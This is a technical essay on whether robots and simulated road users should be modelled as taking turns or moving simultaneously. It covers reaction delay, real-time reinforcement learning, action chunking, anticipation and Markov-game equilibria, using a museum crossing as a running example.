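*Trajeglish* (Philion, Peng and Fidler, 2023) measured how much road users' current actions reveal about one another. Its program predicts traffic much as a language model predicts text, treating each small movement as a word. Within each tenth of a second, the simulated road users choose their moves in order, and each can take account of the moves already chosen. When it was published, the program had the highest score in Waymo's competition, mostly because it modelled interactions better than earlier entries.

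The next move was always easier to predict when the program was given the others' current moves, but the benefit was much smaller once it had more than four time steps (0.4 seconds) of history. A program given only a single moment has everyone's position but not their speed, and the moves already chosen presumably supply some of that missing information. Even with a longer history, letting the moves depend on one another significantly reduced collisions between vehicles.

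None of this shows that drivers see each other's current actions. Philion and colleagues list other reasons for moves in the same step to be related. Drivers interact between the recorded moments. They also use signals that the recordings leave out, such as eye contact and indicators, and some will have agreed who goes first before the recording began. Suppose one driver waves another through. One car stops and the other goes in the same tenth of a second, and their moves are related because both drivers saw the wave. A realistic simulator has to reproduce that pattern. But if a robot car goes when nobody has waved, the other driver has no reason to stop, and a simulator that infers the stop from the robot's move makes the same error as conditional prediction.

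The order in which vehicles choose their moves can affect how often they collide. In one test, Trajeglish controlled a single vehicle while the others repeated their recorded paths. That vehicle collided significantly less often when it chose last, but when it chose first it did no better than a version of the program that ignored current moves. For the competition, Philion and colleagues always let the self-driving car choose first, which they say follows the guidelines. The car then cannot see the others' current moves, but they can see the car's, which makes the car the leader in a turn-taking model with very short turns. The formula on Waymo's page does not allow the others to see the car's current move.

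Recent simulators have mostly gone back to independent choices within a step. *UniMM* (2025) treats road users as acting independently if the step is short enough and the program has enough history, and it uses half-second steps. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) takes a similar approach to save computing time. If each of 20 road users has 8 candidate moves, there are 8²⁰ joint actions, more than a billion billion. Rather than score them all, the 2026 program draws a few plausible joint actions and scores each road user's move against what the others do in the same sample. The paper justifies this by inertia, since vehicles can't change their motion much in 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, so the argument depends on the length of the step.

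Road users' choices are clearly not independent over several seconds. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, points out that predicting each road user's whole path separately fails to match one who yields with one who proceeds. This is consistent with Waymo's rule, because road users coordinate over several seconds by responding to what the others have just done. A simulator can reproduce this while keeping the choices within each step independent.

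### When both believe that they lead

If both agents plan with leader-follower models, each may wrongly assume that the other will see its move and give way. Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, call it a *conflict* when the agents compute different equilibria because they are uncertain who leads.

In their example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle and can change lanes or brake. A second car in the next lane can continue or give way. If the first car changes lanes and the second gives way, the first gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0. If the first brakes and the second continues, the rewards are reversed. If both believe they lead, they crash. If both believe they follow, one brakes while the other gives way, and neither gets where it was going. Each agent reasons correctly from its assumption about who leads, so better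 optimisation by either would not help.

Geary and Gouk ask whether concern for the other driver could settle the matter. Each driver i has an altruism coefficient αᵢ between 0 and 1, and acts on the reward

rᵢ\* = (1 − αᵢ) · (own reward) + αᵢ · (other's reward)

In the lane-change example, driver i values going first at 1 − αᵢ and letting the other driver go first at αᵢ. A driver with α below one half wants to go first, and one with α above one half wants to give way. The drivers conflict when both coefficients are below one half, because both try to go first, or when both are above, because both wait. If all pairs of coefficients are equally likely, this happens half the time. Geary and Gouk call this share the *Area of Conflict*. It is 1 for drivers who use the ordinary leader-follower solution.

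They reduce it further by letting each driver take the other's altruism into account. The reward becomes

rᵢ\* = [(1 − αᵢ) · (own reward) + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) · (other's reward)] / (1 − αᵢαⱼ)

where αⱼ is the other driver's coefficient. This lowers the area to about 0.39. The crossing table gives the same two figures, because there too both agents gain equally from going first. In simulated lane changes with 25 pairs of coefficients, Geary and Gouk found conflicts for 13 pairs with the simpler formula and 9 with the second, close to the predicted shares.

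The method assumes that each driver knows both reward functions and both altruism coefficients. A robot and a visitor meeting for the first time in a museum have none of this information about each other. Even with complete knowledge, nearly two in five pairs would still be in conflict.

### How much people can foresee

A defender of turn-taking models can reply that people start responding to a move before it is complete. They notice that someone is slowing down or looking the other way, and act on what they expect to happen next. *Prediction by Anticipation* (Banijamali, Rohani and colleagues, 2021) models traffic in which some vehicles move partly in response to the anticipated motion of others. If people can usually tell what the robot is about to do, a model that assumes they already know its action may be close enough.

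In the crossing table, suppose that the visitor guesses the robot's move correctly with probability q and responds as if the guess were certain. The robot's average payoff is then −20(1 − q) if it goes and q − 3 if it yields, so going is better only if q is above 17/19, or about 0.89. If visitors guess correctly four times out of five, a planner that assumes they see the robot's move will send the robot into the crossing, where it will lose 4 seconds on average instead of the 2.2 it would lose by yielding.

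The same applies to a robot that tries to read people. Suppose half the visitors go and half yield, and the robot's cameras identify each visitor's choice correctly with probability r, whichever choice it is. If the robot acts on the cameras, its expected payoff is (21r − 23)/2, which beats the −2.5 it gets by always yielding only if r is above 6/7. With r at 0.95, the robot expects about −1.5, so it gains about two thirds of the value of perfect information. With r at 0.8 it gains nothing, because the chance of a collision is still too high for it to go when the cameras report that the visitor will yield.

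This kind of accuracy requires the robot to behave predictably. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) defines *predictable* behaviour as a choice of first movements from which an observer can guess the rest with high confidence. It shows that earlier definitions assumed the observer has a single, correct model of the robot and never doubts it, however strangely the robot behaves. That assumption is unlikely to hold for a museum visitor who has never met the robot. The robot also has to settle on a plan early and keep to it. A planner that recomputes its path several times a second can change the plan that the robot's first movements revealed.

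Observers can also be confidently wrong. In the experiments in *Action Anticipation for Collaborative Environments* (2019), a volunteer predicted the wrong action because the movement she saw resembled the start of a different one. The paper recommends that machines that predict people's actions estimate how uncertain each prediction is, and wait to use it until it has stayed the same over several observations. Waiting makes errors less likely but leaves less time to act on the prediction.

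A simultaneous-move model can also include anticipation. The visitor can predict the robot's next move from its earlier speed or direction, which is part of the shared past on which π depends. The two kinds of model give different predictions when a robot slows down as if to yield but then goes in the current period. In the turn-taking model, the visitor stops in time because the visitor's action depends on what the robot is doing now. In the simultaneous-move model, the visitor has only seen the robot slow down, and is probably already stepping forward.

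## Reaction time, step length and when turns are a fair approximation

If a period lasts a tenth of a second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers only 10 centimetres in it. The world stays almost the same during such a move, so it hardly matters whether a planner's simulated visitor sees the state before or after it. Seeing the robot's last action is nearly as good as seeing its current one. A programmer might conclude that turn-taking models are harmless as long as the turns are short.

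As periods get shorter, turn-taking and simultaneous-move models make increasingly similar predictions, which is probably the best defence of turn-taking models. But people's reaction time doesn't shrink with the period, so both models end up wrong in the same way.

### How old is the newest action a person can answer?

Let h be the length of a period and d a person's reaction delay, the time between something becoming visible and the start of the person's response. A person who begins to move at time t can only be responding to what was visible at time t − d. The newest robot action that had started by then is k periods old, where

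k = ⌈d/h⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose d is 0.25 seconds, roughly what people need to press a button when a light comes on. With periods of 0.1 seconds, d/h is 2.5, so k is 3. With periods of one second, k is 1.

A turn-taking model sets k to 0 for whoever moves second, and a simultaneous-move model sets it to 1 for everyone. The simultaneous-move model is therefore an approximation too. With periods of 0.1 seconds, it lets the visitor respond to the robot's action from one period ago, but a real visitor could respond only to the action from three periods ago. With periods of one second, a k of 1 is right, but the model holds the visitor to one action for the full second, while a real visitor could change course after a quarter of a second.

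The size of these errors is easy to work out. If the robot starts an action at time 0, the visitor's response begins at time 0 in the turn-taking model, at time h in the simultaneous-move model, and at time d in reality. For d = 0.25 seconds:

| Period h | k | Response in the turn-taking model | Response in the simultaneous-move model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5 | 0.25 s too early | 0.20 s too early |
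| 0.1 s | 3 | 0.25 s too early | 0.15 s too early |
| 0.25 s | 1 | 0.25 s too early | on time |
| 0.5 s | 1 | 0.25 s too early | 0.25 s too late |
| 1 s | 1 | 0.25 s too early | 0.75 s too late |

The simultaneous-move model predicts the timing of a visitor's response more accurately when the step length h is less than twice the reaction time d, and the turn-taking model does when h is greater. With one-second steps, like those in the 2019 planner by Lo and colleagues, the turn-taking model that they reject would predict the timing of a quick visitor's response better than their own. But this depends heavily on d. A visitor who needs 0.6 seconds to notice the robot and decide what to do responds 0.6 seconds later than the turn-taking model predicts and 0.4 seconds earlier than the simultaneous-move model predicts, so the simultaneous-move model is closer. Reaction times from laboratory button-pressing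 tasks, where people are waiting for the signal, are close to the fastest that one can expect in a museum.

A simultaneous-move model with short periods and no reaction delay can make a robot's plans too risky, because it predicts that people respond sooner than they do. Long periods can make the plans too cautious, because the predicted response comes too late. Suppose a visitor walks at 1 metre per second, reacts after 0.25 seconds and can then stop instantly, so they walk 25 centimetres before stopping. If the robot enters the visitor's path 20 centimetres ahead, the visitor will walk into it. A simultaneous-move model with 0.1-second periods predicts that the visitor stops after 10 centimetres, and a turn-taking model predicts that the visitor stops at once. If the robot enters the path 50 centimetres ahead, the visitor stops in time, but a simultaneous-move model with one-second periods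 predicts a collision.

Turn-taking models also let only one agent respond, a limitation that the table leaves out. If the robot and the visitor both set off in the same one-second period, each can see this a quarter of a second later and stop, and they end up in the standoff that neither wanted. In the turn-taking model, the leader carries on while the follower gives way. This is a fair approximation if the robot will carry on until the period ends and the visitor can see what it is doing in time to avoid it. The approximation is poor at the last moment of a crossing, when the first quarter of a second decides the outcome.

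### Adding pending actions to the state

When k is greater than 1, a planner can represent the delay by adding to the state the k − 1 *pending actions* that an agent has chosen but not yet carried out. If k is 3, the visitor has already chosen what to do in this period and the next, so the newest information can affect only the period after that. The planner's state is then (s, b₁, b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the two pending actions.

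This makes the planning problem much larger. If the visitor can step in eight directions or stand still, there are 81 pairs of pending actions, so each original state becomes 81 states. The robot can't see the pending actions and has to estimate them from how the visitor is moving. A longer period would reduce k to 1, but the planner would ignore everything that happens within each period. No period h avoids both problems unless it equals everyone's reaction time.

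### Learning in a world that waits

The same fault occurs in models with a single agent. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call the standard scheme "turn-based", because the world pauses while the agent selects an action. In the notation used so far, the scheme is

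P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over the agent's actions a. The agent observes s, and the world is still in s when the action begins. A simulator can make this true by stopping its clock, but a robot in a corridor has no such option. By this definition even a simultaneous-move game is turn-based, because its world stands still between periods while everyone chooses.

In the real-time process that Ramstedt and Pal define instead, the agent has exactly one period in which to choose:

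P(s′, a′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s, a)

Action a is already under way when the agent observes s. While a changes the state to s′, the agent chooses its next action a′, which can depend on s and a but not on s′. The full state of the process is therefore the pair (s, a), made up of the observed state and the action under way. For example, a museum robot may be driving forward when it observes a visitor two metres away. It must choose its next command without knowing where the visitor will be when that command takes effect.

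Ramstedt and Pal prove that adding the pending action to the state turns any real-time problem into an ordinary MDP, so existing algorithms still apply, though they don't necessarily learn well in the enlarged problem. Soft Actor-Critic, then a leading method for continuous control, performed worse in real-time versions of standard simulated tasks than in the versions that paused. It had to learn from experience that a newly chosen action has no effect until the next period. An algorithm with this fact built in learned much faster and earned more reward under the same real-time conditions.

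The new algorithm also beat Soft Actor-Critic in four of six tasks when only Soft Actor-Critic had the advantage of a paused world. Soft Actor-Critic faced no delay there, so better handling of delay can't explain the result. Ramstedt and Pal suspect that their algorithm gained from using one neural network for two jobs that are done by separate networks in Soft Actor-Critic.

### When choosing takes longer than one step

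Large neural networks often need more than one period to choose an action. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this delay affects an agent's *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. The paper divides regret into three parts, which come from having to learn, from inaction while the agent computes, and from acting on old information.

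Suppose the world moves in steps of 0.1 seconds and a robot's network needs 0.5 seconds to compute an action. If the network starts each computation only when the last one has finished, it controls one step in five. In the other four, the robot takes a default action, such as standing still or repeating its last action. Riemer and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss from these default actions continues at the same rate for as long as the agent runs, however much it learns.

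Their remedy is to run several copies of the network with staggered starts. Five copies that start 0.1 seconds apart deliver an action at every step, which removes the inaction. Each action still responds to a state that is five steps old. In the worst case, the loss per action from this delay grows at least in proportion to

1 − pᵐ

where m is the number of steps that pass during the computation and p is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. If p is 0.99 and m is 5, the expression comes to about 0.05. If p is 0.9, it comes to 0.41. In a fully predictable world it is zero, however slow the network.

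With this method, Riemer and colleagues could train networks several orders of magnitude larger than earlier approaches could use. They trained them on real-time simulations of Game Boy games, including Pokémon and Tetris. A museum crossing would be harder than the formula's milder cases because the visitor is the least predictable part of it. More computers would let the robot act at every step, but it would still choose each action without knowing what the visitor did during the computation.

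Robot arms have the same difficulty. Many now run on *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives typical delays. One model with 3 billion parameters sends a command every 20 milliseconds, but on a fast graphics card it needs 46 milliseconds just to process its inputs. A larger model, optimised for speed, took 321 milliseconds, or 16 steps at the same command rate.

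Such models produce a *chunk* of several actions at a time, and the robot carries out part of one chunk before it switches to the next. If it stops to wait for the new chunk, its motion is halting. If it keeps moving, the new chunk may not fit the arm's current position. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the arm above an obstacle, and the new one, which arrives seven steps after its computation began, takes the arm below it. Switching abruptly jerks the arm, and averaging the two paths could steer it into the obstacle.

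Their solution, *real-time chunking*, holds fixed the actions that the arm will carry out before the new chunk is ready. The model then generates the rest of the chunk to continue from them, staying close to the old plan at first and departing from it more freely later. The fixed actions are pending actions in the sense used above, except that they are the robot's own, so it does not have to predict them. Black and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks and 6 real tasks for two-armed robots. The robot could light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds, and it made the same movements 20 percent faster than when it stopped to compute.

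Three papers from 2026 assume this delay. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* calls computing an action within a single step "practically unattainable". According to *FutureRTC*, a robot can either stall so that its next chunk of actions reflects a recent observation, or keep moving and act on an older one. The mobile robot in *Pixel* keeps moving, following its old chunk until the next one is ready. It estimates its current delay from how long recent computations took.

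These methods make robots faster and smoother at handling objects. They don't predict what a person will do, but they do affect who can respond to whom. A robot that needs 321 milliseconds to compute an action responds more slowly than a person who needs 250. Unless it has a separate emergency stop, the robot can't change course for about a third of a second, and an attentive person can see the movement begin and step aside. For that short time the robot is a leader in the game-theoretic sense, even if its programmer didn't intend it to be. This doesn't extend to the several seconds that a driving planner looks ahead, because by then the robot will have responded too.

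### A turn-based game with uninterruptible actions

*Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (2024) is perhaps the most careful attempt to keep turns in a physical task, a turn-based game between a robot arm and a person. Muvvala, Wells and colleagues accept that the real game is concurrent, but they use turns because concurrent games are much harder to compute. They look for rules under which the resulting behaviour will still seem concurrent.

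Their main rule divides the robot's actions into two kinds. Grasping and placing an object are *atomic*, so nothing can interrupt them. The person can interrupt everything else, including the arm's movement towards an object. If the person takes a block while the arm is moving towards it, the person's action counts first and the robot chooses again. This works best when the person is quick, as the model assumes, and the atomic actions are very short. It leaves out the case where a person reaches for a block just as the gripper closes.

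The model also needs a rule for how often the person may act. Earlier work capped the total number of human interventions, so a robot with a cap of 30 would assume after the thirtieth intervention that the person had finished, even though it had good reason to expect more. The 2024 model offers two alternatives. One fixes a ratio, such as one human action for every two robot actions, and doesn't let either agent save up unused turns. The other includes a chance that the person stops intervening for good, which was set at 5 percent at every state in the tests.

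The choice matters because the planner assumes that the person will do whatever most reduces the robot's chance of success. If the person acts once for every robot action, they could undo everything the robot does, so the robot can't guarantee that it will finish. With the 5 percent rule, the person stops after 20 states on average, and the robot can succeed.

Muvvala and colleagues also built the model about a hundred times faster by giving the solver a complete list of transitions instead of a description in the solver's own language. The original method could not go beyond three objects and eight locations. The new one handled three objects and 13 locations, which gives about 394,000 states under the one-to-one rule, and computed a strategy in 21 seconds. With five objects and nine locations, there were 2.3 million states and the computation took about 11 minutes. With ten locations, the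 program ran out of memory.

These benchmarks show that one can compute strategies for the repaired game, at least for small tables. They don't test whether turns are a good approximation when a person and a robot reach for things at the same time. The experiment with a physical robot used tic-tac-toe, in which players already take turns, to test planning when either player might put a marker in the wrong cell.

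The same fix would be difficult at the museum crossing. A grasp is brief and changes the table at a definite moment, whereas walking has no such moment until very late, and pedestrians usually begin to adjust long before then.

### Waiting to see, or acting in advance

A robot can also take turns by choice, waiting until it has seen what a person does. In the terms of the last section, waiting gets the robot V₃ instead of V₁, but it takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the value of the information is greater than the loss from the delay. Hoffman (2010), in *Anticipation in Human-Robot Interaction*, argues that much human-robot interaction is stop-and-go partly because of models like the MDP, which treat perceiving and acting as indivisible events.

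*Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007) compared waiting with anticipation in a simulated factory. A person brought the parts of a cart to a workbench, and a robot fetched the tools to join them. Actions took time, so one partner could do several things while the other was still walking. The *reactive* robot stayed at the bench until the person had put down a part, and then fetched the right tool. The *anticipatory* robot counted which tool had been needed after each earlier stage. It compared the expected times for waiting and for fetching a tool in advance, including the time lost if it guessed wrong.

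The robot stopped waiting sooner when its partner was more predictable. With a simulated partner who always brought the cart's body after its floor, the robot waited the first four times and then began to fetch the welder early. With a partner who brought the body 70 percent of the time and an axle otherwise, it kept waiting for 12 rounds.

Hoffman and Breazeal then analysed data from 27 people, 14 working with the reactive robot and 13 with the anticipatory one. Each person built ten carts. Human and robot moved at the same time in 22.7 percent of the frames with the reactive robot and 32.2 percent with the anticipatory one. The total delay per cart between the person putting down a part and the robot using its tool was 14.6 seconds with the reactive robot and 10.4 seconds with the anticipatory one (437 and 311 frames at 30 frames per second). In the second half of the session, after the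 anticipatory robot had learned more about its partner, its delay was 6.8 seconds.

People also rated the anticipatory robot as contributing more to fluency (5.7 compared with 4.1 on a seven-point scale). But they spent about as much time idle with either robot, and their average time per cart did not differ significantly, although their best times did. Hoffman and Breazeal think ten carts were too few, partly because some people kept changing their building order to see how the robot would respond. They also chose their measures of fluency after the experiment, so the study is better evidence that anticipation makes teamwork feel smoother than that it makes it faster. Hoffman describes a later experiment in which a robotic desk lamp had to light the right spot in the right colour, and there anticipation did significantly reduce the total time.

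Anticipation can also shorten a robot's effective reaction time. Hoffman describes a marimba-playing robot that divides each stroke into a slow part, moving its arm along the instrument, and a fast part, striking the key. It starts moving its arm before the human musician gives the cue, so afterwards it only has to strike the key. If it guesses wrong, it has wasted some movement but hasn't yet played a wrong note.

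### When people should take turns

Taking turns is usually right in conversation, because people who talk at the same time can't understand each other well. Thomaz and Chao (2011), in *Turn-taking Based on Information Flow for Fluent Human-Robot Interaction*, model how a person and a robot pass the *floor*, the right to speak or act, between them. At every step, each is in one of four states: seizing the floor, passing it, holding it or listening. Normally one partner holds the floor while the other listens, or one passes it while the other seizes it.

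If H is the human's floor state and R the robot's, the probabilities for the next step are

P(Hₜ | Hₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁) and P(Rₜ | Rₜ₋₁, Hₜ₋₁)

Neither partner's choice depends on what the other is doing in the current step, so this model of turn-taking behaviour is a simultaneous-move model. It must be, because the partners can both start talking at once after a pause. In a turn-taking model in the game-theoretic sense, one partner could notice the other starting and stay silent, so they would never collide.

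Thomaz and Chao studied when people take their turns by having them play "Simon says" with a humanoid robot that a researcher operated remotely. They analysed data from 23 players. When the robot gave commands, 41 percent of the responses began before it had finished speaking. The best predictor of when a player would respond was the moment the robot had conveyed just enough for the player to know what to do. For example, a player could start playing air guitar after hearing "Simon says, play", because only one of the game's actions began with "play".

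The robot in the experiment did not use this point itself, and finished every gesture and sentence even when the player had already responded. When both began to speak, the robot kept talking and the player nearly always had to back off. Thomaz and Chao then changed the program so that the robot breaks off its action and moves on as soon as it recognises the player's gesture, and stops talking if the player starts to speak at the same time. They expect more overlap between turns in joint physical work such as assembly, where people can respond with their hands while the robot is still talking.

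## The Markov game: definition, rewards and solutions

The crossing table covers a single period. If both agents yield, they are still facing each other, and the table represents everything that follows as a 3-second penalty. A Markov game models the later periods explicitly, with a payoff table for every state. The joint action determines both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state.

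### Definition and value

Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, define a Markov game by six components:

- a number n of agents
- a finite set of states
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), where a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is the joint action
- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a) for each agent i
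- a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1

In every period, all agents observe the state and choose their actions independently. They then receive their rewards, and the game moves to its next state. With only one agent, the game is an MDP, and with only one state and γ = 0, it is a single payoff table.

An agent that always takes the same action in a state plays a *pure* strategy there. An agent that chooses among several actions with fixed probabilities plays a *mixed strategy*. For a robot and a person, let a and b now stand for their individual actions, σ(a | s) for the robot's policy and π(b | s) for the person's. The value of this pair of policies to agent i is

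Vᵢ(s) = Σ σ(a | s) · π(b | s) · [Rᵢ(s, a, b) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) · Vᵢ(s′)]

where the first sum runs over all pairs of actions and the second over the next states. This is one linear equation per state, so a program can solve the whole set exactly.

The crossing becomes a Markov game if a standoff delays each agent by 1 second and returns both to the same choice, while every other outcome ends the encounter. If each agent independently goes half the time, the four joint actions are equally likely. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the robot's value is then V = ¼ · (−20 + 0 − 2 − 1 + 0.9V), or about −7.4.

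The robot can do better by choosing a best response to the person's policy. Its value then satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ Σ π(b | s) · [R(s, a, b) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′)]

With π fixed, the game reduces to an ordinary MDP, as described in the first section, with reward R′(s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · R(s, a, b) and transitions T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b). Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) point out in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that the robot therefore gains nothing by remembering the past or choosing at random against people whose policy depends only on the current state.

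In the repeated crossing, suppose again that the visitor goes half the time. Going is worth −10 to the robot. If it yields every time, its value is V = ½ · (−2) + ½ · (−1 + 0.9V), or about −2.7, so it should yield. It should go only if the visitor goes with a probability below about 0.21. This threshold is higher than the 1/7, or about 0.14, in the one-period table because yielding can now lead to several standoffs in a row.

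### Opposed rewards: Shapley's theorem

A robot without a human model has no π to put into these equations, but it can still plan when the two agents have opposite goals. In *Stochastic games*, Solan and Vieille (2015) credit Lloyd Shapley with the first general dynamic model of a game. His 1953 paper dealt with two players whose rewards always add up to zero. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, he assumed finitely many states and actions, and some chance at every step that play ends. Discounting has the same effect, because one can read γ as the probability that the game continues.

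For a single table M of the first player's rewards, define

val(M) = max_σ min_b Σ σ(a) · M(a, b)

This is the most that the first player can guarantee on average, even if the opponent knows the probabilities σ but not the action that σ will produce this time. In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley showed that the values of the states are the only solution of

V(s) = val[R(s, a, b) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′)]

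and that both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state, however the game reached it.

Suppose the robot wants to leave a room with two doors, and the child who blocked it as a game tries to stop it. If they choose different doors, the robot gets out and earns 1. If they choose the same door, it earns nothing and both choose again. The child's reward is the negative of the robot's. By symmetry, each should pick each door half the time, so V = ½ · (1 + 0.9V), which gives about 0.91. A robot that always tried the left door would earn 0, because a child who had noticed this would always block that door. A turn-taking model in which the child sees the robot's current move also gives 0, whatever the robot does.

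A program can find such values by starting with a guess and applying the equation repeatedly. Starting from 0, the value of the room becomes 0.5, then 0.725, then 0.826, approaching 0.91. Each round shrinks the largest error over all states to at most γ times its previous size, so there can be only one solution.

### Minimax-Q and the soccer experiment

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities. Littman adapted it in 1994 for a program that has to learn by playing. Ordinary *Q-learning* keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward follows from each action in each state, and corrects it after every step. Littman's *minimax-Q* keeps an estimate for each pair of actions. After the program takes action a, sees the opponent's action b, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it updates

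Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, b) + α · [r + γ V(s′)]

where α is the learning rate. It then recomputes V(s) as the val of the table of Q-values for that state, using *linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a sum under linear constraints. The learner needs the opponent's action only after the period is over.

Littman tested the method on a simple soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. Two players can each step in one of four directions or stand still. Both choose their moves, and the program then carries them out in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the other player. The best defence is therefore to stand where the attacker wants to go.

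Under this rule, an opponent who has learned any deterministic attack can block it indefinitely. In one position that Littman illustrates, the attacker can get past the defender by stepping down or by standing still and waiting for an opening. If it chooses between these at random, the defender sometimes guesses wrong.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. In each pair, one policy trained against a random opponent and the other against another learner using the same algorithm. He then tested each policy against a random player, a deterministic player he had written by hand, and a *challenger*, a new Q-learner trained to beat that policy while it stayed fixed. The table gives the percentage of games each policy won.

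| Opponent in the test | Minimax-Q, trained against random play | Minimax-Q, trained against its own kind | Q-learning, trained against random play | Q-learning, trained against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-written player | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Its own challenger | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last policy looks best in the first two rows. It had learned, by luck, a defence that was perfect against the hand-written player, but it won none of about 1,200 games against its challenger. The minimax policies should have won half of their games against their challengers, since the game is fair. They won fewer, which shows that a million steps were not enough for them to reach the optimal policy.

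Littman argues that even a program that keeps adapting needs this guarantee, because a devious opponent could first teach it a bad policy and then exploit it. Few museum visitors would do this to a robot. The more serious limitation for robots is that most people they meet are not opponents, so a policy that guards against the worst a person could do misses the gains from cooperating.

### Three equilibria at the crossing

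When rewards are neither opposed nor identical, the usual solution is a *Markov perfect equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy depends only on the current state and is a best response to the others' policies from every state, including states that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, such as a visitor threatening to walk into any robot that goes first, because once the robot is in the crossing, carrying out the threat would hurt the visitor too.

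Every game with finitely many agents, states and actions has at least one such equilibrium if it discounts later rewards. Fink proved this in 1964. Deng and colleagues give a proof that resembles Nash's for single tables. It adjusts all policies at once by the rule

new σ(a | s) = [σ(a | s) + g(a)] / [1 + Σ g(a′)]

where g(a) is the amount by which action a does better than the current policy in state s, or 0 if it does no better. In the one-period crossing, if both agents go half the time, going is worth −10, yielding −2.5 and the policy as a whole −6.25. Yielding is better than the policy by 3.75, so the rule lowers the probability of going from 0.5 to 0.5/4.75, or about 0.11. The rule is continuous, and by a theorem of Brouwer such a rule must leave some set of policies unchanged. For those policies, no action does better than what the agents already do, so they form an equilibrium.

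Besides the two pure equilibria shown in the first section, the crossing table has a mixed one. An agent chooses at random only if both actions are worth the same to it. The robot's two actions are worth the same when the visitor goes with probability 1/7, the threshold from the one-period table. The visitor's payoffs mirror the robot's, so the robot must also go with probability 1/7. Each then has an expected payoff of −20/7, or about −2.86. They collide in 1 encounter out of 49, about 2 percent, and stand facing each other in 36 out of 49.

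This is worse for both agents than either pure equilibrium, where even the one who gives way loses only 2 seconds. The robot could guarantee the same expected payoff without knowing anything about the visitor. If it goes once in 21 encounters and otherwise yields, it expects −60/21, or −2.86, whatever the visitor does.

In a mixed equilibrium, each agent's probability also depends on the other agent's payoffs, not its own. Suppose the visitor is frail, and the visitor's payoff for a collision is −200 instead of −20. The robot must now go with probability 3/201, or about 1.5 percent, to keep the visitor willing to choose at random. The visitor still goes with probability 1/7, because the robot's payoffs are the same. A frail visitor seems unlikely to behave this way, so the mixed equilibrium may be a poor model of human behavior for a planner to use.

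A robot that knows all three equilibria still has to choose which one to play, a problem game theorists call *equilibrium selection*. At the crossing, if each agent plays its part of the pure equilibrium it prefers, they collide. The problem doesn't arise when rewards are exactly opposed, because all equilibria then have the same value and neither agent loses anything if they play their parts of different ones.

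### What a shared reward leaves open

Giving both agents the sum of their rewards removes the conflict of interest but still leaves two equally good joint actions, as the first section explained. Passing in either order is then worth −2, a standoff −6 and a collision −40.

If each agent goes with probability p, independently of the other, going is worth −2 − 38p to either agent and yielding is worth −6 + 4p. The two are equal when p is 2/21. The expected shared reward is then about −5.62, and in 82 percent of encounters both agents yield and stand facing each other. Two agents with only one period to choose in cannot do better if they follow the same rule and have nothing to tell them apart, as with two copies of the same robot program.

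With separate rewards and the mixed equilibrium, the two agents lost about 5.71 seconds in total. Giving each other's losses the same weight as their own therefore saves them about a tenth of a second, while agreeing on who goes first would save another 3.6 seconds.

Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, studies Markov games in which all agents share one reward function. To settle such ties, the designers can impose a *convention*, which he also calls a social law, or the agents can learn one by interacting. For example, whoever comes from the right might go first. This works only if both agents know the convention and can see what it refers to. Boutilier proposes learning or imposing conventions for individual states, so the robot and a regular visitor could work out who goes first at this crossing without relearning the rest of their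 routes.

The agents could also communicate before they choose. Suppose the robot lights up an arrow to announce that it will wait, and this delays both agents by c seconds. The shared reward is then −2 − 2c, which is better than −5.62 if c is less than about 1.8. Two robots that signal at the same moment can send conflicting signals.

A third remedy is correlated play. A lamp above the crossing could show one of two colours at random, one meaning that the robot goes first and the other that the visitor does. With the original, separate rewards, each agent then expects −1 instead of −2.86. Neither gains by disobeying the lamp, because that causes either a collision or a standoff. Joint behaviour with this property is a *correlated equilibrium*. The agents still act at the same time without seeing each other's current action, but both have seen the lamp.

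A shared reward also makes it harder to value a state. In a later paper, *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Boutilier adds the state of the coordination mechanism to the planner's state. Suppose a detour around the crossing would delay the pair by a total of 3 seconds. The crossing is worth −2 if they have already settled who goes first, so they should use it, but −5.62 if they haven't, so they should take the detour. The robot and the visitor may be standing in the same places in both cases, so a planner that records only their positions can't choose correctly in both.

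All this assumes that both agents know the shared reward function. In some games only the human knows the goal, and a convention about who goes first does not solve this additional problem.

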